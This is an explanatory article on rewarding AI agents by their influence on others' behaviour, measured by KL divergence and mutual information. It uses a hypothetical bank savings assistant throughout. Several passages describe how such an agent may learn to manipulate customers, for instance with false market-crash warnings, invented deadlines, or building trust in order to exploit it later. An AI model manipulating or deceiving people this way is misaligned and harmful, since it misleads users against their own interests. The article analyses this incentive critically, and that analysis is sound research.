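# Rewarding an AI for changing what people do: influence measured by KL divergence, and the incentive to manipulate

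## Background: policies, rewards and the idea of paying for influence

An influence reward is a score an artificial agent earns by changing how someone else acts. For example, a bank might use an assistant to advise a customer on savings. Each month the customer either saves spare money or spends it. The bank estimates how likely each choice was before the advice and how likely it is afterwards, then scores the assistant by the size of the difference.

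A bank could have sensible reasons for building this. It wants to know whether the advice leaves the customer better off, but that may take thirty years to show, while a change in monthly choices shows within weeks. Advice that changes nothing can also seem unnecessary. But the score has no term for the customer's welfare. The assistant gets no reward for telling a customer with a sound plan to carry on, and it can get a large one for frightening the same customer out of that plan. A false claim changes choices as much as a true one if the customer believes it. An agent trained on such a score may therefore learn to manipulate people. Whether it does depends on what the score compares, what else the agent is rewarded for, and how the person responds.

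In this example, the assistant is the influencer and the customer is the target. The same terms apply when both are computer programs, the setting in which researchers first developed the reward.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent takes an action, the environment responds with an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and its policy picks the next action. For the savings assistant, an action is a message, and the observations are the customer's replies and later transactions. The customer is therefore part of the environment, and a change in the customer's habits has the same mathematical role as a change in the position of a chess piece.

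A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The probabilities for one situation form an action distribution. An observer can describe a bank customer's behaviour as a policy, even though the customer doesn't consult a written one. For example, on payday, with a particular balance, the customer might have a 50% chance of saving and a 50% chance of spending, written (0.5, 0.5).

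The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected total:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the function that assigns the reward, $\pi$ is the policy, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that might happen from the starting situation $s_0$ onwards. Because the rewards are summed, an agent can do well by accepting a low reward now in exchange for a higher one later. An assistant might therefore earn more reward overall by first having several uneventful conversations that build trust, if a trusting customer is easier to influence afterwards.

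How does a program find such a policy? One of the earliest methods, REINFORCE, shows the principle that many later ones share. The agent plays through a number of episodes, which here would be whole conversations, and records the total reward, or return, of each. It then nudges the adjustable numbers in its policy, usually written $\theta$, in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

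$G_i$ is the return of episode $i$. It weights the gradient term, which is the change in $\theta$ that would make the action taken at that step more probable. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update raises the log-probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers it for actions that led to low ones.

Suppose the assistant happened to claim in one conversation that interest rates would collapse next week, and the customer's choices shifted a lot. In another, it explained account fees, and the customer's choices shifted a little. After the update, the claim about interest rates becomes the more likely message. Whether the claim was true doesn't affect the update unless it affects the return. This can happen even if neither the assistant nor its designers intend to mislead anyone.

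### Measuring a change in behaviour

To score the assistant, the bank has to turn two action distributions into one number. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In an influence reward, $P$ is the target's action distribution after the influencer has acted, and $Q$ is a baseline, an estimate of what the target would have done otherwise. The baseline can be chosen in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal, but the arithmetic is the same for each. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

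Say the customer starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the assistant's advice brings the probabilities to (0.9, 0.1), which are illustrative figures. Then

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats.}$$

This number can be read as extra surprise. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines the surprise of an outcome as minus the logarithm of the probability an observer gave it, so rare outcomes are very surprising and near-certain ones hardly at all. An observer who has not heard about the advice still thinks the customer is at (0.5, 0.5), so every choice the customer makes has a surprise of 0.693 nats. A second observer, who knows the true figures are now (0.9, 0.1), has an average surprise of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the divergence, and it measures how badly the old description of the customer now fits.

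The assistant would have earned the same 0.368 by moving the customer from even odds to (0.1, 0.9), where they spend nine times in ten. The formula uses the probabilities of the actions but no information about which action is better. The divergence is also never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. An agent whose only reward is this number therefore gets zero for leaving a person's behavior unchanged and a positive reward for any change, including one for the worse.

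The order of the two distributions matters. If the customer starts at (0.9, 0.1) and ends at (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.511 nats, even though the two pairs of numbers are the same as before. Half the time, the uninformed observer now sees an outcome to which they gave only a one in ten chance. The divergence is smaller in the opposite direction because an observer who expects even odds is never very surprised. If the baseline gives an action zero probability and the target gives it a positive probability, the divergence is infinite. This asymmetry is one reason why people who work with the measure avoid calling it a distance, since a distance is the same in both directions.

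Research on influence often uses a related quantity, mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists several equivalent forms of mutual information, including an average of KL divergences. For each value of the first variable, one measures the divergence of the second variable's distribution given that value from its distribution when the first is unknown, then averages over the values of the first. Suppose the assistant sends one of two messages with equal probability, and the customer's choice probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) after the first message and (0.1, 0.9) after the second. Someone who doesn't know which message was sent should expect (0.5, 0.5). Each of the two distributions has a KL divergence of 0.368 nats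 from (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between message and choice is also 0.368 nats. If the customer ignored the messages, it would be zero.

### Where the idea came from

Designers usually reward an agent for progress at a task, such as points in a game, but these rewards can be rare or specific to one environment. Intrinsic rewards are meant to get around this by rewarding the agent for something generally useful, sometimes with no task reward at all. A familiar example is curiosity, which in its common form rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, so it keeps exploring.

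The influence reward derives directly from empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's sequence of actions and what it later observes, maximised over the ways the agent might choose those actions. A robot in a locked room has little empowerment, because most of what it does leads to the same few outcomes. Giving it the key increases its empowerment even if it stays where it is, because empowerment measures what the robot could bring about.

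In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded an agent for influencing another agent's behaviour rather than the future state of the world. At each step, the influencer considers other actions it could have taken and estimates how the other agent would have responded to each. Its reward is the KL divergence between the other agent's response to the action the influencer took and the average of those responses. Jaques and colleagues proved that in expectation this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, and they call it a social form of empowerment.

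Influence rewards were meant to help agents coordinate. Agents that learn independently are bad at sharing a resource or taking turns at an unpleasant job. Some earlier remedies needed rewards written by hand for one environment, and others required the agents to see each other's rewards. An influence reward can avoid both requirements, because in one version an agent only has to watch what the others do and learn to predict it. The hypothesis was that agents whose actions depend on each other would learn to coordinate, and in two simulated games about shared resources, groups with influence rewards collected more than groups without them.

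Jaques and colleagues also said where the argument might fail. Some influence is arguably necessary for coordination, since two agents moving an object together have to respond to each other, but an agent may also influence another in a non-cooperative way. They thought this less of a problem when the influence runs through messages. A listener that learns from its own task reward has no reason to act on useless messages, and a speaker that sends unreliable ones will lose its influence over time. This reasoning depends on the two meeting repeatedly, and Jaques and colleagues said it may not hold in one-shot encounters. It also depends on the listener finding out whether the message was any good. Neither condition is well met when a customer asks once about moving a pension and learns decades later how it went.

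Shah and colleagues describe the 2018–2019 reward as given to an agent for its causal effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". This accurately describes the influence term, but in most of the original experiments the agents also learned from a task reward, and each of the two rewards had its own weight.

### Influence as the goal and influence as a means

Robotics researchers separately study machines that influence people. In a standard example, an autonomous car merging into a busy lane edges over, and the driver behind slows down, opening a gap. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) count a robot's behaviour as influential only if it changes what the human does in a way that increases the robot's own performance. They set aside measures based on how far people deviate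 from their normal behaviour because, they argue, not every deviation is meaningful.

The car is rewarded for things like the distance it travels and the gap it keeps from other vehicles, and changing the driver's behaviour is a means to those. If the lane is empty, or the driver was about to make room anyway, the car merges and loses no reward. The savings assistant is rewarded for the change in behaviour itself, so it gets zero reward for leaving alone a customer who was already going to make a good decision. The car has no reason to influence anyone once it has merged, but the assistant has a reason as long as it can change the customer's behaviour further.

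This difference is easy to miss because designers who reward influence typically want it as a means to something else. Jaques and colleagues wanted coordination, and the bank wants better finances for its customers. But the agent learns from a reward that makes influence a goal in itself.

Influence can still do harm when it is only a means to another goal. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that keep cutting in may make human drivers more aggressive, and a sales program that earns a commission can have a strong incentive to lie. Rewarding influence directly also gives an AI an incentive to change people even when no task calls for it.

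A working definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the target, exploiting a weakness or bypassing the target's judgement. An accurate comparison of two accounts' fees is ordinary persuasion, while an invented deadline ("this rate ends tonight") is manipulation by almost any definition. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the influencer must intend the effect, whether it must hide what it is doing, and whether the target must come to harm. Intent is especially hard to apply to a learned policy, because REINFORCE can make the policy more likely to invent the deadline without anything that most people would recognise as a plan to deceive. The fee comparison and the deadline might both move the customer from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), in which case the reward would be 0.368 nats for each.

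## How the reward compares two distributions over a person's actions

The reward depends heavily on rare choices, and a customer who can only save or spend has none. Suppose instead that the bank's customer has a sound savings plan and each month keeps it, switches to another fund or sells everything. Without contact from the assistant, the probabilities of these choices are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The assistant can stay silent, send a fee comparison that makes switching more likely, or warn of a market crash, which makes selling more likely. All the numbers are illustrative.

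| Assistant's action | How often | Keep plan | Switch fund | Sell everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Fee comparison | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Crash warning | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

### Building the formula

Jaques and colleagues start with the target's action distribution given what the influencer did, $p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)$. Agent $k$ is the influencer, agent $j$ is the target, and $s^j$ is the situation as the target sees it. If the assistant sends the crash warning this month, the customer's distribution is (0.70, 0.09, 0.21).

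Next, we replace the warning with each of the other things the assistant could have done and keep the rest of the month the same. This gives the distribution over the customer's actions after silence and after the fee comparison. The customer's memory also has to stay the same, because otherwise an earlier event could affect both the assistant and the customer and look like the influence of one on the other. The agents in the original experiments were neural networks that carried an internal memory from one step to the next, and the full formula holds that memory fixed.

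The third step is to average the distributions, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to take that action:

$$p(a^j\mid s^j)=\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)$$

The tilde marks an action the influencer might have taken. The sum includes the action it did take, with its usual weight. This average is the marginal baseline, which for the customer is (0.80, 0.14, 0.06).

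The influence is the KL divergence of the first distribution from this average:

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.80}+0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.14}+0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.06}=-0.093-0.040+0.263=0.130\text{ nats.}$$

The same calculation gives 0.100 nats for the fee comparison and 0.048 for silence. Silence earns a reward because the baseline is an average that includes months when the customer heard from the assistant, and a customer left alone behaves differently from that average. The baseline can be thought of as the forecast of an observer who knows the assistant's habits but not what it did this month. This is more accurate than Jaques and colleagues' description of it as the target's policy "if it did not consider" the influencer, which suggests a customer left alone.

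If there are several targets, the influencer receives the sum of their divergences:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\Big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\right]$$

So a total of 0.26 nats might come from two people who each changed as much as this customer, or from one person who changed a lot more. The influencer's whole reward at that step is then

$$r^k=\alpha e^k+\beta c^k,$$

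where $e^k$ is the task reward, such as a customer's satisfaction rating, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the designer picks.

The formula measures influence over at most one time step. In the basic version, the influencer moves first and the target responds within the same step. In the later versions, Jaques and colleagues measured the effect on the target's action in the next step.

### Why the expected reward is mutual information

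Write $x$ for the influencer's action, $y$ for the target's action and $z$ for everything held fixed. The influencer takes action $x$ with probability $p(x\mid z)$, so its expected influence reward for one target is

$$\sum_x p(x\mid z)\sum_y p(y\mid x,z)\ln\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid z)}.$$

The two probabilities outside the logarithm multiply to $p(x,y\mid z)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(x\mid z)$ then gives

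$$\sum_{x,y}p(x,y\mid z)\ln\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}=I(X;Y\mid z),$$

which is the definition of the mutual information between the two actions in situation $z$. For the savings assistant, the average of 0.048, 0.100 and 0.130, weighted by how often it takes each action, is about 0.082 nats. Someone who learns what the assistant did this month becomes that much less uncertain, on average, about what the customer will do.

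The result holds on average, and only if the baseline weights each of the influencer's actions by its actual probability. Jaques and colleagues point out that whether a trained agent maximises the mutual information depends on how the learning goes. They preferred to reward each action by its own divergence, because an agent can more easily learn which of its actions were influential if those actions get larger rewards. Mutual information alone would give one number for the whole mixture of silence, fee comparisons and warnings.

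### Why correlation is not yet influence

Two actions can have high mutual information without either affecting the other. Imagine that the assistant sends a crash warning in every month when the market falls and stays silent otherwise, and that the market falls in half of all months. One customer never opens the messages but watches the market, and sells with probability 0.21 when it falls and 0.01 when it doesn't. A second customer ignores the market but reads the messages, and sells with probability 0.21 after a warning and 0.01 after silence. (Both switch funds with probability 0.09 regardless.)

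The bank's records look the same for both customers, with mutual information of 0.062 nats between message and choice. But the assistant influences only the second customer. The first customer's choices are correlated with the messages because the market affects both.

Telling the two apart requires knowing what would happen if somebody changed the message. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and intervening. If we only observe the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, those days may cluster in one season. If we intervene by setting the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer affects how long it runs.

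Research on driving shows how easily correlation can be mistaken for influence. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes an interactivity score for pairs of road users, and *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies it to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The score is the KL divergence between two forecasts for one car, one made without knowing the other car's future path and one made knowing the path it actually took. The score exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the part of the dataset chosen for interaction, against 48% in the standard part, so it does reflect interaction to some extent. But the second forecast uses a path that was observed rather than set by an intervention. If a pedestrian steps out and both cars brake, knowing that one car braked could improve the forecast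 for the other even though neither driver was reacting to the other.

Jaques and colleagues deal with this problem by holding the situation fixed. In a month when the market fell, replacing the warning with silence doesn't change how the customer who watches the market is likely to act, so the reward is correctly zero.

The formula also gives zero for the customer who reads the messages, even though silence would have made a big difference to them. The baseline is an average that weights each alternative by how likely it was in that situation. Because this assistant always sends the warning when the market falls, the warning gets all the weight and the baseline equals the actual distribution.

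Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, worked on this problem in statistics, years before anyone proposed the influence reward. They draw causal relations as arrows between variables and measure an arrow's strength by imagining that someone cuts it. The target still needs some input in place of the real one, so they feed it values drawn at random from the influencer's overall behaviour, ignoring the situation. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the world as it was and the world after the cut:

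$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y}=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\ln\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}p(y\mid x',z)\,p(x')}$$

This is nearly the expected reward of Jaques and colleagues, except that the weights in the denominator are $p(x')$, the influencer's action probabilities across all situations, instead of $p(x'\mid z)$, its probabilities in this one. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that works less well in the elderly, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or wishes. For the savings assistant, it means sending the same number of warnings in randomly chosen months. Causal strength gives the right answer for both customers: zero for the one who never opens the messages and 0.062 nats for the one who does.

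This answer takes more knowledge, though, because one has to know how the customer would respond to a warning in a calm month, and no warning has ever come in a calm month. Janzing and colleagues assume that such responses are known and acknowledge that they can't be learned from records alone. In their basic version, Jaques and colleagues could look directly at the target's policy network, which isn't possible with a person. Estimating the responses from data is a separate problem.

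Causal strength would also need some changes to work as a reward. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) notes that it is an average and doesn't show how influence differs from one occasion to the next, which is what a learning agent needs. It doesn't assign responsibility either, because the strength of the arrow from message to customer is designed not to depend on what led the assistant to send the message. A warning that the assistant forwards from a manager can have the same causal strength as one it composes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) therefore treats a variable's own contribution, beyond what it passes on from its causes, as a separate question.

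### Three baselines

Cutting the arrow doesn't detect the influence of an assistant that sends the crash warning every month, whatever the market does. The replacement message is drawn at random from the assistant's overall behaviour, so it is always another warning. The marginal baseline and the customer's actual distribution are therefore both (0.70, 0.09, 0.21). The influence reward is zero, even though the warnings have raised the chance that the customer sells everything from 1% to 21%.

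An assistant that warns in 99 months out of 100 and is silent in the other is rewarded in almost the same way. Each warning earns practically nothing, and the silent month earns 0.193 nats because the customer's behavior that month differs from what has become normal.

With the marginal baseline, the reward measures how much difference it made that the influencer took this action rather than one of the others it tends to take, so an influencer that only ever does one thing gets zero reward. Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which depends on how much the cause really varies, from potential influence, which is the most mutual information one could get by choosing the cause's values freely. Empowerment uses the same maximum. The assistant that always warns has no factual influence, but its potential influence is at least 0.082 nats, since it could go back to the mixture in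 the table.

One way to make the reward depend less on the influencer's habits is to give every possible action equal weight. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) do this in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, where they use almost the same measure to detect when a robot arm can affect an object. If the bank did this with the three options in the table, the baseline would be about (0.77, 0.16, 0.08), and each crash warning would earn 0.098 nats even if the assistant sent nothing else.

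Seitzer and colleagues also concluded that the measure can show whether the agent has influence in a given situation but can't separate the actions that caused something from those that didn't. Suppose the arm is next to an object and moves away from it. The object stays put, but another action would have pushed it, so you still need to know what the arm did to know where the object ends up. By that test, every action in this situation counts as a cause, including moving away. Jaques and colleagues do reward individual actions, and the 0.048 nats for silence is an example of the same effect.

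To measure how much the customer's behaviour differs from what it would have been without the assistant, the bank needs to compare every distribution with the no-contact baseline, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Silence now earns zero, the fee comparison earns 0.163 nats and the crash warning earns 0.463, however often the assistant sends it. Driving research also uses this kind of baseline. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) contrasts forecasts that take the other car's path into account with methods that remove the other car from the scene.

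The two baselines are related by a simple piece of algebra. For any baseline $q$ that doesn't depend on the influencer's current action,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,q\big]=I(X;Y)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(Y)\,\|\,q\big].$$

With the mixture in the table, the assistant's expected reward, measured against no contact, is 0.157 nats. Of this, 0.082 is mutual information and 0.075 is the KL divergence of the customer's average behaviour from the behaviour of a customer left alone. The marginal baseline sets the second part to zero. For the assistant that always warns, the first part is zero and the second is 0.463, so the marginal baseline misses all of its influence. Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength similarly equals the conditional mutual information plus a divergence, so mutual information with the situation held fixed can underestimate causal strength but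 never overestimate it.

The no-contact baseline is a problem because someone has to decide what counts as no contact. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this baseline partly because some agents have no action that leaves the world alone; a parked car, for example, still blocks the lane. The savings assistant can stay silent, but a customer who is used to a monthly message may take silence as a sign that something is wrong. The baseline also depends on whether "no contact" means no message this month or no assistant since the account opened.

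The third option is the earlier-policy baseline, which compares the customer now with the same customer in the same kind of situation at an earlier time:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{now}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{earlier}}(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

This has the practical advantage that both distributions describe things that happened, so nobody has to guess what would have followed from a message the assistant didn't send. The drawback is that the reward measures how much the customer has changed but not why. A customer who loses a job and sells everything produces the same reward as one who was frightened into selling. Also, once the bank updates the baseline to include the new behaviour, a customer who continues it produces a reward of zero, even if the assistant is still sending the messages that sustain it.

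### A different response and a lasting change

People use "changing someone's policy" to mean either changing how they would act in a given situation or changing the situation so that they act differently. Suppose the customer gets a crash warning in March and sells. By April the customer has reinvested, and with no message that month, their action probabilities are back to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The warning changed the customer's situation but not their policy in the technical sense, which always gave a 21% chance of selling after a warning.

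Now suppose that after a year of warnings the customer has become nervous, and sells with probability 0.21 in a month with no message. This time the situation is the same as it was a year ago, but the rule that connects situations to actions has changed.

Jaques and colleagues' formula detects only the first kind of change. It compares two distributions for the same target at the same moment, with the same memory, and changes only the influencer's action. If the nervous customer now has the distribution (0.70, 0.09, 0.21) after any message and after silence, the formula gives zero because the nervousness affects both distributions equally. The no-contact baseline also misses the second kind of change if it removes only this month's message. If it removes the assistant's whole history with the customer, it detects both kinds, but it requires an estimate of how the person would have turned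 out after a year without the assistant.

An earlier-policy baseline detects the lasting change, as long as it compares like situations. If the assistant sent no message in either December or January, comparing the two months gives a divergence of 0.463 nats for the nervous customer. If it sent a warning in December but nothing in January, the bank can't distinguish a nervous customer from a calm one who has just read something alarming. Designers who use this baseline must decide whether the message is part of the situation, because that choice changes what the reward measures.

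A reward for immediate responses can still encourage lasting changes, if the changed person responds more strongly to later messages.

The distinction between the two kinds of change also depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation includes everything the customer remembers, the nervous customer might be following the same rule as before, applied to a longer history of warnings. Sagheb and colleagues likewise write the human's policy as a function of everything that has happened so far. To keep this manageable, their robot models a person as having a hidden strategy that determines the current response and hidden parameters that determine how the strategy changes with experience.

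They had a good reason to include the second part. In one of their studies, a simulated autonomous car cut in to slow human drivers down. It used a model in which people always respond to the same move in the same way. Forty-five participants online and 10 at a steering wheel each met the car 36 times. At first the drivers tended to give way. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car more often and those at the wheel got further along the road, although the online change wasn't significant at roundabouts. The drivers at the wheel had practised beforehand until they scored well consistently, so better driving skill is an unlikely explanation. The car made the same kinds of move throughout, but the drivers' policy changed.

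An earlier-policy baseline would give the car a positive reward for this, since the drivers ended up far from where they started, even though the car was doing worse and worse at its task. This wouldn't count as influence under the formal definition that Sagheb and colleagues use. They call a new robot policy influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's original policy and the human responds to it with a policy different from their baseline one.

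That definition gives a yes or no, while the influence reward gives an amount. Taken literally, the definition doesn't require the change in the human to cause the robot's gain, though Sagheb and colleagues clearly intend that. It also has no condition about whether the human is better off. The condition on the robot's reward is meant to exclude changes that don't benefit the robot, but it excludes almost nothing if that reward is itself an influence reward, because any policy that changes the human more then has a higher reward for that reason alone.

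### The choice of measure

The table compares KL divergence with two other measures of the difference between the two distributions, for three partial shifts away from the no-contact probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The fee comparison and the crash warning each lower the probability of keeping the plan by 20 percentage points. A third message makes the customer more committed to the plan. All values are in nats.

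| Customer's new distribution | KL, new from baseline | KL, baseline from new | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), more switching | 0.163 | 0.121 | 0.034 |
| (0.70, 0.09, 0.21), more selling | 0.463 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| (0.99, 0.009, 0.001), more keeping | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.022 |

In the usual direction, shown in the first column of numbers, the divergence is almost three times as large for moving 20 percentage points to selling as for moving 20 to switching. Selling started at 1%, so its probability is now 21 times as high, while the probability of switching has only about tripled. Even for shifts this modest, the divergence depends heavily on how rare the new behaviour was before, though this comparison doesn't show which behaviour earns the most overall.

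Reversing the order weights the logarithms by the old probabilities, so the measure responds most to actions that used to be fairly common and have become rare. In the third row, the chance of switching drops from 9% to 0.9%, which is enough to put the reassuring message ahead of the fee comparison. The direction of the divergence can therefore change which of two messages earns more reward. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* mentions the asymmetry as a reason why other measures might suit some purposes better.

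The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by averaging the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, even if the customer does something that had zero probability before. In the table it ranks the messages in the same order as the usual KL divergence, but the gap between selling and switching is smaller.

Under some assumptions, the direction of the KL divergence doesn't matter. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) scores a self-driving car's influence on nearby traffic by the KL divergence between two forecasts of another driver's path. Both forecasts are bell curves with the same fixed spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two average paths and is the same in either direction. Those assumptions don't fit a choice between keeping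 a plan and selling everything, so the two directions can differ.

Jaques and colleagues also tried pointwise mutual information, which uses the single action that the target took:

$$\ln\frac{p(a^j\mid a^k,z)}{p(a^j\mid z)}$$

With the marginal baseline of (0.80, 0.14, 0.06), the assistant receives $\ln(0.21/0.06)$, or 1.25 nats, if the customer sells after the crash warning, and $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or −0.13 nats, if the customer keeps the plan. Unlike a divergence, this reward can be negative. Its average over what the customer might do after the warning is the same 0.130 nats as before, and averaging over the assistant's actions as well gives the mutual information. The expected reward is therefore the same, but each reward is noisier because it depends on one choice.

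Jaques and colleagues found that the reward worked about equally well with any of these measures. In the basic version, the best settings used the Jensen-Shannon divergence in one game and pointwise mutual information in the other, and in the two later versions they used KL in both games. These settings came from a random search that also varied many other things, so they are weak evidence for preferring one measure. The finding is also about how well groups of agents did in two games, so it doesn't show that the measures would be interchangeable for the savings assistant, where one measure gives a higher reward for a fee comparison and another gives a higher reward for reassurance.

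*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* also describes a measure that compares distributions of rewards instead of paths, so a change counts only if it matters for someone's task. This requires knowing what each road user is trying to do, which may be hard to find out. In the savings example, we would need to know what the customer wants the money for.

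## How the divergence is estimated

The savings example has so far used exact probabilities for what the customer does after silence, a fee comparison and a crash warning. A real bank has to estimate these from what it can observe, so the assistant's reward is only as accurate as the estimates. How accurate they can be depends mostly on whether the target is a program or a person.

### Reading the target's network

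In the basic version of their experiments, Jaques and colleagues used centralised training, in which one program has access to the neural networks of all the agents while they learn. The target's network takes in what the target sees, its memory of earlier steps and the influencer's latest action, and it outputs a probability for each thing the target might do. At each step, the procedure is roughly this:

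1. The influencer chooses an action.
2. The program feeds that action into the target's network, together with the target's current observation and memory, and records the resulting action distribution.
3. It repeats step 2 for the influencer's alternative actions, with the same observation and memory.
4. It calculates the marginal baseline and the reward from these distributions, using the formula given earlier.
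5. The target draws its real action from the distribution in step 2, and the game continues.

The imagined actions never happen in the game. A network of this kind updates its memory whenever it processes an input, so every query has to start from the same stored copy of that memory. Otherwise, the target's second output would be affected by the first query.

The influencer must act first because the target's network takes the influencer's action as an input. If the influencer's network also took the target's action from the same step, neither agent could choose an action. Jaques and colleagues therefore split their five agents into influencers and targets, with one to four influencers, and measured only the influencers' effect on the targets.

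When there are too many possible actions to try them all, the program can sample some. For their robot arm, Seitzer and colleagues draw $K$ actions at random and average the predicted outcome distributions. Each distribution makes up $1/K$ of the average, so none of its probabilities can be more than $K$ times the corresponding average probability, and the estimated divergence can't exceed $\ln K$. With two sampled actions, the estimate is at most 0.693 nats, however strong the real influence is.

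Rounding error can hide very small influences even when the policy is readable. Suppose a message moves a target from even odds to (0.5001, 0.4999). The two terms of the KL divergence are about +0.0001 and −0.0001, which nearly cancel and leave 0.00000002 nats. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning keep about seven significant digits, so rounding the logarithms can produce an error of similar size. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, avoids the cancellation by rewriting the sum so that no term is negative. His examples test only the arithmetic and don't measure its effect on training. For an influence reward, the effect is probably small, since the error matters only when the influencer has almost no influence.

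### Learning to predict the target

Agents that train separately can't read each other's networks, so Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of other agents, a second set of layers attached to the one that processes what the agent sees. At each step, the model predicts what every other agent will do next, given all the agents' latest actions and what the influencer can see. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action each agent actually took, so a confident wrong prediction brings a large penalty.

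To compute its reward, the influencer queries the model with its real action and then with each alternative. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, except that the model predicts the target's action in the next step, so no agent has to act first and every agent can influence every other.

The basic version holds the target's observation and memory fixed at the moment of choosing. With this delay, the target's next observation has to be free to change, because the target sees the influencer's move and then responds to it. The influencer's own view and memory stay fixed instead, along with the target's last action. The model therefore has to predict how the game will change and how the target's hidden memory will affect its response, without observing either directly.

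Jaques and colleagues expected these predictions to be worse for agents the influencer couldn't see, which would make the reward noisy. So the learned-model version gives the reward only when the target is in the influencer's field of view. They acknowledged that this could encourage agents to stay close to each other, but considered that reasonable because humans also seek company. A bank that, for the same reason, rewarded its assistant only for customers whose accounts the assistant could observe might encourage it to keep people logged in.

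Another weakness, which the rule doesn't address, is that the influencer takes only one action per step, so training can correct the model's prediction for that action but not for the alternatives. The baseline also uses the predictions for the alternatives, which can be accurate only if the influencer has taken those actions before in similar enough situations.

### When the target is a person

A bank can't observe a customer's policy directly, and it can't test two messages on the same customer under identical conditions, because a customer who gets the fee comparison an hour after the crash warning has already read the warning. The bank also sees only one choice each month, while the formula requires a probability distribution over choices. If a customer keeps the plan after a warning, their chance of selling may have been 1% or 21%, and one choice gives little evidence of which.

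Confounding also becomes a problem again with customers. Jaques and colleagues could rule out hidden common causes because they had built all the models, knew the inputs and could store every value, but nobody has such a record of a customer's worries, conversations and news reading.

The most reliable substitute is a randomised comparison. The bank sends the warning to randomly chosen customers and nothing to the others, then compares how often each group sells. Because the market no longer determines who gets a warning, it can't produce a false correlation between warnings and sales. The comparison assumes that customers in one group don't pass the message on to the other, and that both groups remain in the data. If the most frightened customers close their accounts and disappear from the records, the warning's effect will look smaller than it was.

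The bank could instead study one customer repeatedly, choosing at random which months get a message. This assumes that the months are comparable, that each message wears off before the next month, and that the customer's policy stays the same. The last assumption is often false; the drivers in the study by Sagheb and colleagues changed how they responded to the same car within 36 encounters. Choosing monthly also gives only 12 observations a year.

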